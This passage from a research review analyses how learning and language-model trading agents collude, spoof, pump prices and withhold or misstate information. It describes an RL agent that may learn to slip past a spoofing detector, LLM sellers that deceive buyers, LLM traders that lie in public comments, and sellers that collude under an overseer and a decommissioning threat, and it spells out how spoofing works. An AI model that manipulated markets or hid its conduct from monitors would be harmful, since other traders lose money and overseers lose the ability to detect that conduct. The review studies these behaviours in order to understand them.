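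This is fairly strong evidence against punishment among traders that could see each other's orders. A model instructed to punish raised its intensity by 0.34 there, far more than a typical test needed to detect. The evidence is weaker for traders that saw only the total order flow, because even the instructed model then responded by just 0.06, about the smallest response a typical test could detect.

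The prompted models' cartel-like scores had simpler causes. When noise trading quadruples, a lone trader should quadruple its orders, but models that didn't reason before answering barely changed theirs. A pair of Qwen3-8B models scored −5.10 in a market with little noise and 1.37 in one with four times as much. GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning, adjusted to the noise but traded about half as much with one rival as it did alone. That happens to be close to the cartel's order with one rival, but the model didn't trade any less when Tran and Yu added a second. Only GPT-5.5 traded at the Nash benchmark throughout.

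In the pricing game, one prompted model, GPT-5.2, punished a 10% price cut by matching it in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one.

### Genuine or spurious collusion

Economists are having the same argument about product prices. Tran and Yu list several papers that trace the high prices of Q-learning firms to the way the algorithms learn. One is by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022), whose work is also the source of the counterfactual updates. Another is *Collusion by mistake*, by Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov (2024). Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel (2026) examined the Q-learning algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used.

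Calvano and colleagues answered their critics in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023). They accept that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and call this spurious collusion. They argue that genuine collusion requires strategies that reward cooperation and punish deviation, and that which of the two appears depends partly on how the algorithms explore. By this standard, the low-noise traders of Dou and colleagues, but not the high-noise ones, are candidates for genuine collusion.

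Dou and colleagues add that most earlier examples of high profits without punishment relied on restricting what the algorithms could do. Their own traders over-pruned even though they had a memory of past prices and trained for a very long time.

A response to a deviation isn't conclusive evidence of collusion either. In one of Tran and Yu's pairs, two copies of a trained Llama model responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, which looks like punishment. But they also lowered their prices after one of them raised its price by 10%. Any departure from the usual price led to lower prices, so the response to the price cut may not have been punishment.

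High prices can also have causes unrelated to learning. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained four simulated power stations to bid in a small electricity grid. They chose three suspicious cases from 18 markets and forced one station in each to bid competitively. In two cases, other stations temporarily lowered their bids, which reduced that station's profit, and then returned to their earlier bids. In the third, no station punished the change.

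They then retrained the stations to be short-sighted and nearly without memory. The punishment disappeared, but the bids did not fall systematically. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou think this was partly because limits on the power lines left some stations with little competition. In the low-noise market of Dou and colleagues, by contrast, extra profits vanished when traders could no longer see the last price. Learned punishment can therefore exist in a market without being the main reason for its high prices.

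Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that one class of learners will compete. They call an action dominated if some other action has earned more in almost every round so far. An agent that almost never chooses dominated actions is domination-avoiding. If two such agents play a standard pricing game like the one Calvano and colleagues used, their prices end up within two steps of the competitive price on the grid of allowed prices.

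Many common learning methods belong to this class. The theorem still applies if an agent remembers past prices, as long as it runs a separate learner of this kind for each situation. It doesn't cover Q-learners, because they also count future profits and so can choose an action that earns less in the current round if it leads to higher profits later. It isn't enough to meet the weaker and more familiar requirement that an agent do at least as well on average as the best fixed action. Nisan and Zerah construct agents that meet this requirement and still reach arbitrarily high prices.

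Their theorem also helps to distinguish holding back through learning errors from collusion. In the low-noise market of Dou and colleagues, an order of 167 earns more than an order of 125 in practically every round, whatever the other trader does. A domination-avoiding agent would give up the smaller order, so only an agent that looks beyond the current round would keep it.

In Kyle's auction, noise makes this comparison less clear. When the asset is worth a dollar more than expected and the other trader holds back, the Nash order earns more than the cartel's order in only 64% of rounds. The cartel's order is not dominated in Nisan and Zerah's sense, so their result does not rule it out. An agent can therefore keep placing it without looking ahead.

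### Market makers that learn

Market makers can make similar errors, although they have no private information to protect. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo (2025) studied Q-learning market makers that quote prices to clients who know more than they do. The market makers learned to protect themselves against these clients but still charged more than the competitive price. Dou and colleagues point out that these algorithms were stateless, meaning they kept no record of past prices. They couldn't respond to a rival's last quote, so a threat of punishment can't explain their extra profit.

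Rama Cont and Wei Xiong found something similar with neural networks. Their simulated dealers, each learning separately, ended up with a wider gap between buying and selling prices than in the Nash equilibrium.

A wider gap between the market maker's buying and selling prices can also keep information out of prices. Suppose a trader knows that an asset is worth $100.30. If the market maker offers to sell at $100.20, the trader buys, and others can learn from the purchase. If the offer is $100.40, the trader doesn't buy and reveals much less. The trader hasn't chosen to conceal anything, and the market maker doesn't know what information it has kept out of the price.

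Dou and colleagues report that their results for informed traders hold when the market maker also uses Q-learning. The traders and the market maker could therefore make learning errors at the same time, although it isn't clear whether those errors would add up.

### Uninformative prices without a strategy of hiding

Tran and Yu's Q-learners show how much information a learning error can keep out of the market. The table converts their intensity indices into the share of variance in the asset's value that the order flow reveals, assuming that the traders always use their average intensity and that the market maker adjusts its prices to them.

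| Traders | Intensity index | Share of variance revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Nash benchmark | 0 | 67% |
| Q-learners with counterfactual updates | −0.10 | 68% |
| Patient Q-learners | 0.86 | 53% |
| Cartel benchmark | 1 | 50% |
| Short-sighted Q-learners | 1.24 | 45% |

The short-sighted learners reveal the least, even less than a cartel. They ignore the future, so they can't be saving information for later or avoiding punishment. They place small orders because they underestimate the profit from larger ones. This conceals information in the sense that others learn less of what the traders know, but no trader has a strategy of hiding it.

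The best way to make prices more informative depends on why the traders hold back. Hiding past prices from them can break up a cartel that depends on watching those prices, but would do little about over-pruning. Better learning methods should reduce over-pruning, but might make it easier for traders to learn the threats that sustain a cartel.

The traders' owners also have different incentives in the two cases. An owner whose agent over-prunes is giving up profit and could discover this by trying larger orders, since a single deviation gained about 23% of a round's Nash profit and the rival didn't react. If all the owners did this, the traders would return to competition and prices would reveal more. In an enforced cartel, the rival would punish the same experiment, and the owner would learn to keep orders small.

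## Learned false signals: spoofing, benchmark manipulation and price pumping

An agent that keeps its orders small only withholds information, while one that sends false signals leads others to believe something untrue. False signals can't be profitable in Kyle's single auction. Real exchanges offer more opportunities because they run all day, they publish unfilled orders, and some traders buy simply because the price has been rising.

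In simulated markets with these features, agents rewarded only for profit have learned to manipulate prices. How much of the manipulation they had to discover for themselves varies a lot, because the designers chose which actions an agent could take and who else was trading.

### How an order that never trades can mislead

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose an order book shows offers to buy 300 shares at the best buying price and to sell 300 at the best selling price. A trader who wants to buy cheaply posts a small offer to buy, then an offer to sell 900 shares. The book now shows about 300 shares wanted and 1,200 for sale. Some traders who read the book conclude that the price is about to fall and immediately sell to the best buying offers, including the spoofer's. The spoofer then cancels the offer to sell.

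The trader's private information is its plan to cancel its offer, and it may know nothing special about the asset's value. Genuine large offers hide the false one, much as noise traders hide the informed trader in Kyle's model, because readers of the order book can't tell them apart. If most large offers were false, readers would do better to ignore them.

Spoofing fails when nobody reads the order book, because the large offer changes nobody's behaviour and the trader still runs the risk that someone accepts it. Simulations by Gu (2024) include traders who ignore the order book and others who use it to predict prices, and spoofing can mislead only the second kind. Spoofing is impossible in Kyle's auction, which has no standing offers to read and no orders to cancel.

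### A Q-learner that finds spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a Q-learner into a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred made random offers around their private valuations, and another 500 traded whenever the price differed from their own estimate of the value. The other ten were fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book.

The learner's reward was the dollar gain or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It had six possible actions:

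- buy a fixed number of shares at once
- post an offer to buy slightly below the current price
- cancel its open offers
- cancel them and post a new one near the current price
- sell all its shares
- do nothing

After ten simulated days of training, the learning agent made up to $120,997 a day, more than the $88,985 that Byrd's first hand-written spoofing program averaged. Byrd had also trained a neural network to recognise the hand-written program's behaviour, and it gave the agent an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to spoof.

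With offers of 1,500 shares, the ten book readers together lost about $5.0 million a day, according to Byrd's averages. The learner kept about 2.4% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. The book readers followed fixed rules and kept relying on the book however much they lost, so the experiment can't show whether spoofing would still be profitable against traders who learn.

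The learner had to discover little more than which order of actions was profitable. The designer set the size of the offers, and a single action kept an unfilled offer close to the market price, which is one of the steps in the hand-written spoofing program. Before any learning, Byrd also checked that a fixed policy could spoof profitably using the same six actions.

A restricted version of the learner that could only buy immediately, sell immediately or do nothing made $405 a day, with a detector score of practically zero. This shows that an agent can make money in the market without spoofing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cancelling, because the restricted agent couldn't post offers either. An agent that could post offers but not cancel them would be a closer comparison. Removing the ten book readers would show whether the extra profit depends on misleading someone.

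The learner only has to discover that the price tends to rise after it posts a large buy order, and that selling at that point is profitable. The design doesn't require it to represent what other traders believe.

### Changing the reward to discourage spoofing

Byrd then tried two ways of steering the learner away from spoofing. Both used the detector, which analyzed the agent's last 20 orders and cancellations.

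One method scaled down the reward from each profitable sale:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score).

A profit of $1,000 counts as $100 if the detector's score is 0.9. The other method changed how the agent chose its actions and left the reward unchanged. Before each choice, it multiplied each action's estimated value by 1 minus the score that the action would produce. Suppose an agent estimates the value of posting an offer at 2 and of doing nothing at 1. Using the same rule as Byrd's agent to turn estimates into probabilities, it would post the offer 73% of the time. If posting would raise the score to 0.9 and doing nothing would leave it at zero, the agent would post the offer 31% of the time.

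| Learner | Its daily profit | Detector score | Average daily result of the nine slower book readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not post or cancel offers | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| All six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| All six, adjusted reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| All six, adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The final column gives some reason to doubt Byrd's description of the last two agents as profitable without learning to spoof. Each slower book reader still lost nearly 50 times as much as it did alongside the restricted agent. The agents' profits were about 50 times the restricted agent's, and the traders who ignored the book still gained. The spoofing agent's results show the same pattern on a larger scale.

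Some of the damage may be incidental, since even a genuine large buy order affects traders who read the order book. But the agents may also have learned a form of manipulation that the detector missed. The final detector used only the type and direction of each order, because those two features identified the hand-written program almost perfectly. It ignored size and price, so it can't distinguish a huge order next to the market price from a tiny one far away. A learner whose reward depends on such a detector gains by avoiding the patterns the detector recognises, even if it still misleads other traders. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only what the detector recognises.

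### When spoofing is the best available strategy

Byrd's result concerns one learner in one invented market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked when any successful learner would learn to spoof. Their trader is a market maker that posts offers on both sides of the book. It tries to maximise its expected wealth, minus a penalty for holding too much or too little of the asset. At each step it sees its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The researchers count it as spoofing when the trader posts a large offer and, at the next step, an offer on the opposite side, though it has no separate action for spoofing.

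The main result is that, under certain conditions on the order book, spoofing is part of the best strategy for some range of inventory penalties if large offers can tilt the book. A lower penalty makes spoofing more frequent because it reduces the harm if someone accepts the large offer and leaves the market maker with shares to unload. A narrower gap between the best buying and selling prices makes spoofing less attractive. If the gap were zero, the market maker could correct its inventory at once for free and would have no reason to spoof.

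Cartea and colleagues found that the conditions held for every Nasdaq stock they examined. They conclude that an algorithm will learn to spoof these stocks for some range of penalties. This conclusion applies to algorithms that find the best strategy. Many don't, including the PPO brokers of Wong and Campajola, which lost money in a game with a known solution.

The conclusion also depends on how traders respond to an imbalanced order book. Cartea and colleagues measured how often orders arrived in each state of the book in April 2023. The last two columns show their arrival rates multiplied by their average order sizes.

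| Stock | Immediate sell orders per second, sell-heavy book | Same, buy-heavy book | Shares sold per second, sell-heavy book | Same, buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.606 | 0.058 | 39 | 8 |
| Intel | 0.139 | 0.013 | 19 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 0.475 | 0.286 | 10 | 20 |
| Tesla | 0.750 | 0.529 | 19 | 64 |

More sell orders arrive when the book is sell-heavy, as spoofing requires. Cartea and colleagues say that more shares are sold too, but their figures for Microsoft and Tesla imply that fewer are sold, because the orders are much smaller. They also report that an offer to buy is most likely to trade when the book is sell-heavy, and this probability matters in their model, rather than the number of shares sold.

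A harder problem is that these are records of ordinary trading. Bad news could fill the book with sell offers and also make people sell immediately, without the offers causing the sales. A false offer would then tilt the book but attract few extra sellers. Cartea and colleagues allow for false offers that sometimes fail to tilt the book, but they assume that a book tilted by false offers draws the same response as one tilted by genuine offers.

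In their model, the market maker sometimes benefits if the large offer trades, because the tilted book then helps it reverse the trade quickly at a profit. Such an offer fits their definition of spoofing but not the usual one, which requires an intention to cancel.

Cartea and colleagues also studied two market makers in the same stock. If the two had trained separately, their spoofing strategies either complemented each other or conflicted, depending on how much of the stock each held at the start. If they learned in the same market, they came to coordinate, for example by taking advantage of each other's false offers.

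*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) also uses an RL framework to analyse spoofing, but builds the manipulation into the model. It helps explain what makes manipulation attractive to a trader already set on it, but it isn't evidence that an agent would discover manipulation for itself.

### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

Some contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published figure calculated from recent trades. A trader with a large enough contract can profit by moving the benchmark, even if the trades that move it lose money.

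In Kyle's model, a trader who knows nothing about the asset can still profit by moving its price. Suppose the trader holds a contract that pays $10 for every dollar the auction price rises. With the price impact λ fixed at ½, buying five units raises the price by $2.50 on average, because the market maker allows for the possibility that the purchase reflects good news about the asset. The trader overpays by $12.50 in total, but the contract pays an extra $25. The net gain of $12.50 is the most the trader can expect from any order size. A market maker who knew about the contract could anticipate the five units and subtract them from the order flow, so the trader has a reason to keep the contract private.

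Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied benchmark manipulation in a simulated market, using both simple fixed trading rules, which the background traders followed, and strategies learned through deep RL. The manipulator and the traders as a whole did worse in the market itself, but the manipulator gained more on the benchmark than all these losses combined. The extra money comes from outside the market, from whoever holds the other side of contracts tied to the benchmark.

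Unlike Byrd's experiment, this one casts one trader as the manipulator and gives it a contract that pays when the benchmark moves in its favor. The RL agent had to learn how to move the benchmark cheaply, but the experiment's design had already made manipulation worthwhile. Real firms hold such contracts, so an agent rewarded for a firm's total profit could have the same incentive without anyone naming manipulation as the goal.

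### An agent that also controls what others read

Traders can also send false signals in words. In a pump and dump scheme, someone buys an asset, spreads exaggerated good news about it and sells once others have pushed up the price. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tested whether an RL trader would learn to do something similar if it could influence social media posts.

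About every 30 seconds, the RL agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number between −1 and 1 that set the mood of a post about the stock. A small language model wrote the post, using recent orders and a description of the mood, such as "extremely negative". The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. The agent received neither the text of the post nor any explanation of what the mood number did.

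The other trader in the experiment read a random sample of posts about once a minute. It used a separate language model to classify their mood and traded assuming the price would follow that mood. Both traders worked in a replay of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days. Byrd ran 180 trials without posts and 180 with them.

| Average daily result | Posts off | Posts on |
|---|---|---|
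| RL agent | $533 | $803 |
| Trader who reads posts | −$17 | −$20 |

The RL agent's profit rose by 50%, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader through its posts. That is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it sounds.

The agent gained $270 a day while the trader it supposedly misled lost only about $2.50 more, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from the replayed orders. This could happen if the misled trader's purchases moved the price and the agent then traded with others at the new price, but the totals don't show that this happened.

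Chance could also explain part of the gain. If all the runs were independent, the $270 gain would have a standard error of about $200, based on the spread in Byrd's results. The true uncertainty may be smaller, since both conditions used the same five days and much of the spread probably comes from differences between days. Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour it had learned from. When it traded alone, without posts, its average profit fell from over $500 in that hour to about $20 in a later period.

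Two further checks would help. One is to see whether the posts turned positive when the agent was about to sell. The other is to let the agent choose the mood of the posts but publish them with a random mood. If its profit stayed just as high, its control over the posts couldn't explain the profit.

The agent could set the mood of its posts directly, so it only had to learn when to do so. Nothing linked the mood to its holdings or forecasts, so it had no honest default to depart from. Some of the false statements came from the language model alone, such as a post reporting that 10,000 shares had been sold within minutes.

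As in the spoofing experiment, the manipulated trader could not learn. Byrd suggests replacing it with an RL agent to test how much manipulation it takes before the agent starts to ignore the posts.

### Pumping a price by buying

An agent can mislead trend followers just by buying, without making false offers or posts. Suppose each unit bought raises the price by $1 and each unit sold lowers it by $1. A trader that buys ten units in tiny pieces raises the price by $10 and pays an average of $5 above the starting price. If nobody reacts, it sells them on the way back down for the same average price and earns nothing. But if trend followers respond to the rise by pushing the price up another $2, the trader sells at prices from $12 down to $2 above the starting price, for an average of $7 above it. It makes $20 at the expense of those who bought near the top.

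When trend followers are in the market, a purchase eventually moves the price more than selling the same amount to exit does. Kyle's argument for constant price impact rules out profiting from this difference in equilibrium, but trend followers who use a fixed rule don't adjust their behaviour to prevent it.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, showed that searching only for profit can lead to market manipulation. The simulated market had 900 ordinary traders, who set prices using the asset's fundamental value, recent price changes and random noise. Each trader gave the fundamental value a random weight between 0 and 1, and recent price changes a random weight between 0 and 100.

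The learning method was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection. Each candidate was a fixed list of 800 choices, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

1. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists.
2. It played each list in the simulated market and measured the profit, valuing any shares left at the end at their fundamental value.
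3. It kept the 400 most profitable lists unchanged. It replaced most of the others with combinations of two lists from the top 400, and changed some of their choices at random.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets in all.

In the best list, the agent bought heavily at the start, and the price rose. The price kept rising for a while even though the agent was buying much less, because the ordinary traders were following the trend. The agent then sold at higher prices than it had paid.

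Mizuta repeated the search in a version where the agent's trades had no effect on prices, as when developers test a strategy on historical data. With the best list, the agent then mostly bought shares below their fundamental value and did not manipulate the price. Firms that train agents only on historical data therefore run less risk of the agents learning to manipulate prices, though such an agent could still move prices in a live market.

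Unlike Byrd's Q-learner, this agent could not post or cancel offers, so its tactic came entirely from the timing of ordinary purchases and sales. The tactic was easier to discover because the market contained many trend followers and every trial used exactly the same traders with the same random numbers. The algorithm could therefore tailor its list to one particular day, including how the other traders would react at each moment. The agent observed nothing while trading, and its list would be useless on any other day.

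Mizuta ran the complete search only once in the market where trades moved prices, and argues that one case is enough to show that such learning is possible. That seems right, but one case doesn't show how often it would happen, or whether an agent could do it in a market it hadn't seen before.

### Informed traders that plan ahead

Mizuta's agent worked alone and needed a market that repeated itself exactly. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) considers several informed traders that learn to pump a price together. Winston Dou is writing the paper with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. Georgia State University, which hosted a seminar on the paper, described it as a preliminary draft.

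Planning here means anticipating how an action now will change the situations the agent faces later. Goldstein contrasts "coupled Q-learning", which includes planning, with the "reactive" Q-learning of the earlier experiments on holding back. A reactive learner can also value future profits, but when a long sequence ends in a large profit, it raises its estimate for the last step first and its estimates for earlier steps only as it passes through them again. It is therefore slow to learn that buying an overpriced asset now may pay off several rounds later. A planning agent can compare courses of action using its expectations about what comes next.

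The market contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but only up to a limit. When the asset's value rises, the informed traders buy together and push the price above the new value. After the trend followers buy too, the informed traders sell their holdings together, and the price returns to the true value. When the asset's value falls, they can do the same in reverse.

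Each trader is tempted to sell before the others. In the example with trend followers, suppose two traders buy five units each, at an average of $5 above the starting price, and the price reaches $12. The outcome depends on who sells first:

| How they sell | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Together | $10 | $10 |
| First trader sells everything before the second | $22.50 | −$2.50 |

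At the top, then, each trader would rather break the plan. Dou calls this time inconsistency. The second obstacle Dou identifies is that the traders can't easily punish one that breaks the plan unless a large bubble has formed. In the earlier market for short-lived assets, by contrast, a trader that stopped holding back faced aggressive competition in the next round.

The planning agents nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more complicated version of the strategy in which traders hold back until the price moves too far. When trend following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles. Goldstein reports that neither competitive traders nor reactive Q-learners did this. The reactive agents' collusion made prices respond too little to the informed traders' knowledge, while the planning agents made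 prices respond too much and then reverse.

The comparison suggests that planning matters when several agents have to coordinate over time. Pumping doesn't always require it, since Mizuta's algorithm found a pump by trying complete sequences of trades. Reactive learning can be enough for a shorter tactic such as spoofing, which Byrd's Q-learner learned. Strong trend following also helps explain the pumping, because trend followers are the buyers who make the bubble profitable.

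The planning agents use their private information to let the price catch up with the value and then push it further, whereas Kyle's trader slows the information's release. Because the initial rise is a correct response to good news, the further push is harder to recognise. Anyone watching only the price would see a single upward movement, and only the informed traders would know when it had passed the true value.

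## Language-model traders and what they leave unsaid

Most of the agents described so far could reveal private information only through their orders. A language-model trader can also write public comments, messages to other traders and reports to the person it works for, and it can leave information out of any of them.

A Q-learner begins with no knowledge of markets, so if it hides something, it has learned to do so by trading. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human text, including accounts of poker, negotiation and insider trading, and then from further training in how to respond to people. It may therefore hide information without any trading experience, and the prompt may also push it to do so. Nobody trained the models in the experiments below on trading profits, so profit could shape their behaviour only through the past results included in some of their prompts.

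### Three audiences

A trading agent can hide information from the market, from its rivals or from its principal, meaning the person or firm it trades for.

Kyle's informed trader hides private information from the market. Traders can also hide it from rivals, which stops them from competing for the same profit, although traders in a cartel need their rivals to see some of what they do. Both kinds of hiding benefit the trader's principal.

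An agent rewarded only for profit gains nothing by misleading its owner, unless an owner who knew the truth would cancel the trade or withhold the reward. Concealing orders from a market maker is therefore weak evidence that an agent would deceive its owner, and vice versa.

### Private facts in a prediction market

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) studied how traders hide information from rivals. Three language models traded shares that paid £1 if a company's profits passed a target and nothing otherwise. The outcome depended on three facts about the company's sales, each equally likely to be true or false. Each trader privately knew one or two of these facts, and together they always knew enough to determine the outcome.

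| Structure | Each trader knows | Shares pay £1 if | The actual facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All true |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | Two true, one false |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All true |
| Very Hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All true |

A formula set the price and took the other side of every trade. Under this formula, a trader who cares only about the current round does best by trading until the price equals its estimate of the probability. In the Easy structure, the first trader knows that one fact is true, which makes the probability 75%. If the price starts at 50p, this trader buys until it reaches 75p. The second trader can infer the first fact from this rise, combine it with the fact it already knows, and buy until the price is almost £1. The first trader then earns about £41 and the second about £29.

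The formula involves no inference from the orders, so a trader can hide its information only from the other two traders. In the first three structures, a trader who follows this rule has already revealed its fact through the price, so the trader gains nothing by leaving it out of a comment. In the Very Hard structure, several combinations of facts lead to a price of 50p, so a comment can reveal more than the trade does.

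Galanis ran the first wave of 1,772 markets in January 2026, with eight models arranged in twelve teams. The traders took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. In half of the planned markets, they could post a public comment with each trade. They also wrote private notes to themselves, which let them carry out a plan over several turns. The instruction in some prompts was to maximise profit in the current round only. In the others, the strategic prompts, it was to maximise profit over all their rounds and to consider how each trade would affect the other traders' beliefs. In a second wave of 1,728 markets, the prompt also included a summary of the first wave's results.

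### What the comments left out

Galanis reports that agents hoarded information on average in 99% of markets. This figure is the share of markets in which private notes were longer on average than public comments. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40.

A difference in length is weak evidence of withholding, because a trader can reveal its whole signal in four words or write a long comment that reveals nothing. The models were also told to write two separate explanations, one for everyone and one that only the trader would see, which encouraged them to write different things.

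For a more direct measure, Galanis had one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, classify each comment as revealing the trader's private fact, avoiding it or stating the opposite. A regression using these judgments shows what made withholding and lying more or less common, but not how common they were overall. The strategic prompt barely changed the odds of withholding or lying. Adding the summary of earlier results, which included the finding that public comments had no effect on accuracy, multiplied those odds by about 2.4.

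Withholding and lying were also more common in the harder structures. Compared with the Easy structure, the odds were 3.9 times as high in the Very Hard structure and 3.3 times as high in the Medium one. A comment could reveal more than a trade in the Very Hard structure, but in the Medium one a good trade would have revealed the same fact anyway. How often the traders withheld or lied therefore didn't closely follow what they stood to gain from it.

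In one market that Galanis prints in detail, the first trader's order did not match its stated belief. The market used the Easy structure and the strategic prompt. The trader put the probability at 75% in its private note, then bought 534 shares, which pushed the price from 50p to more than 99p and suggested far more confidence than it had. In the note, it described this price as still below its belief. At its 75% estimate, the trade would lose about £65 on average, while stopping at 75p would have earned about £13. Its public comment mentioned only "my analysis" and left out the fact it knew.

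Market prices are better evidence of withholding than word counts. In the Very Hard structure, any two traders know all three facts between them, so two honest comments would settle the question. Yet the typical market there was no more accurate than a coin toss, and across the whole experiment, allowing comments made no measurable difference to accuracy. Either traders revealed too little in their comments or the other traders failed to use what they revealed.

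The prompts set profit as the goal and warned that other traders might act strategically, but they never told the traders to conceal anything. The traders probably withheld information because of habits formed in training, which this kind of prompt brought out.

### More openness in rounds 3, 6 and 9

The comments became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that lasted nine rounds. The table shows the odds of withholding or lying in those longer markets, relative to the first trader's opening comment. I converted these odds from the regression.

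| | First turn | Second turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader (rounds 1, 4, 7) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Second trader (rounds 2, 5, 8) | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Third trader (rounds 3, 6, 9) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Galanis concludes that this behavior comes from matching familiar patterns, with the models treating multiples of three as possible endings, rather than from reasoning backwards from their own final trade. A trader that was planning ahead might protect its information while it had turns left, then reveal everything on its last turn, when doing so would not reduce its profit. But the timing does not fit this explanation. In a nine-round market, round 6 is nobody's last turn, and the third trader still has a reason to withhold information. The first and second traders were also not clearly more open on their own last turns.

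The first two traders' silence is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. Revealing a fact on the last turn doesn't affect profit, so a trader that cares only about profit has no reason to do it. The third trader's openness in round 6 is harder to reconcile with a plan.

The pattern may have a simpler explanation, which Galanis acknowledges can't be fully ruled out. The third trader, who always acts in rounds 3, 6 and 9, may just be more open throughout. The table fits this explanation at least as well, since the third trader was no more open in round 9 than in round 3. It is also unclear why a model would expect a nine-round market to end in round 3, since the prompt Galanis prints gives only the length of the current market and the models have no memory of other markets. Changing the order of the traders would help distinguish the two explanations.

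On either account, the traders didn't adjust how open they were based on how many turns they had left. The first trader in the printed market seems not to have known how many it had. In round 4 of 6, it wrote in its private note that it should keep its options open for rounds 5 and 6, but those turns belonged to the other two traders.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within 10p of the correct value.

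| Structure | January models | April models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The April results cover prices but not comments, so they don't show whether stronger models withhold more information. Two thirds of the April markets in the Very Hard structure ended near 50p, but this isn't a sign of concealment, because even perfect reasoners would leave the price at 50p for the first two turns. The third trader then has to work out what those unchanged prices imply. Among the January models, the more capable ones withheld information or lied roughly as often as the others.

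### Sellers who know the quality of their goods

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, moved the problem from finance to online shopping. GPT-4o runs both the sellers and the buyers. Sellers choose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying. The sellers hide information from the customers they trade with.

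The researchers compared two ways of keeping sellers honest. In the first, buyers rate their purchases and later buyers see the ratings. In the second, a seller can also back its claim with a deposit, which a buyer can win by paying a small fee and showing that the claim was false.

Suppose high-quality goods sell for $10 and cost $7 to make, while low-quality goods sell for $6 and cost $4. An honest seller earns $3 on a high-quality item and $2 on a low-quality one, but a seller that advertises a low-quality item as high-quality earns $6. If that seller has put down an $8 deposit and the buyer challenges the claim, the seller loses $2 instead. A seller can avoid this risk by offering no deposit, but buyers can see that the deposit is missing and may become suspicious.

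Lei and colleagues found that the sellers exploited weaknesses in the ratings system without instruction, and that deposits reduced the deception. An earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers had produced both results.

The design made it easy for sellers to discover that they could lie, because each seller chose the true and the advertised quality separately. The sellers also remembered their past profits, so some may have learned within a session that lying was profitable. That would be closer to learning from profit than anything in Galanis's markets, although the model itself stayed the same.

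### Sellers with a private channel

Sellers who want to keep prices high have to share their intentions with each other while hiding them from buyers and regulators. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would use a private channel to do this.

Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, which put the competitive price at $90. In each round, the sellers named the lowest price they would accept and the buyers named the highest they would pay. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their bid and ask. In most conditions, the sellers could send one another a message every round, which the buyers couldn't see. The prompt contained an instruction to maximize profit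 but no suggestion to collude.

The researchers also tried two kinds of pressure. One was a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy profit margins. The other was an overseer program that read the messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited all further messages to five characters.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (approximate) |
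|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column follows from the profits and the average margin over cost. When the sellers could send messages, they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their written plans contained more talk of coordination. But they sold far fewer lots and earned less on average. Five sellers who each sold one lot in every round at the competitive price would together have earned $1,500, more than twice the profit in any of these conditions.

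The evidence that messages raised trade prices is also limited. There were only ten sessions with messages and ten without, and the uncertainty ranges for the two average prices overlap. Another language model scored coordination by reading the sellers' plans, and Tran and Yu found in their audit of language-model traders that such plans can be a poor guide to behaviour.

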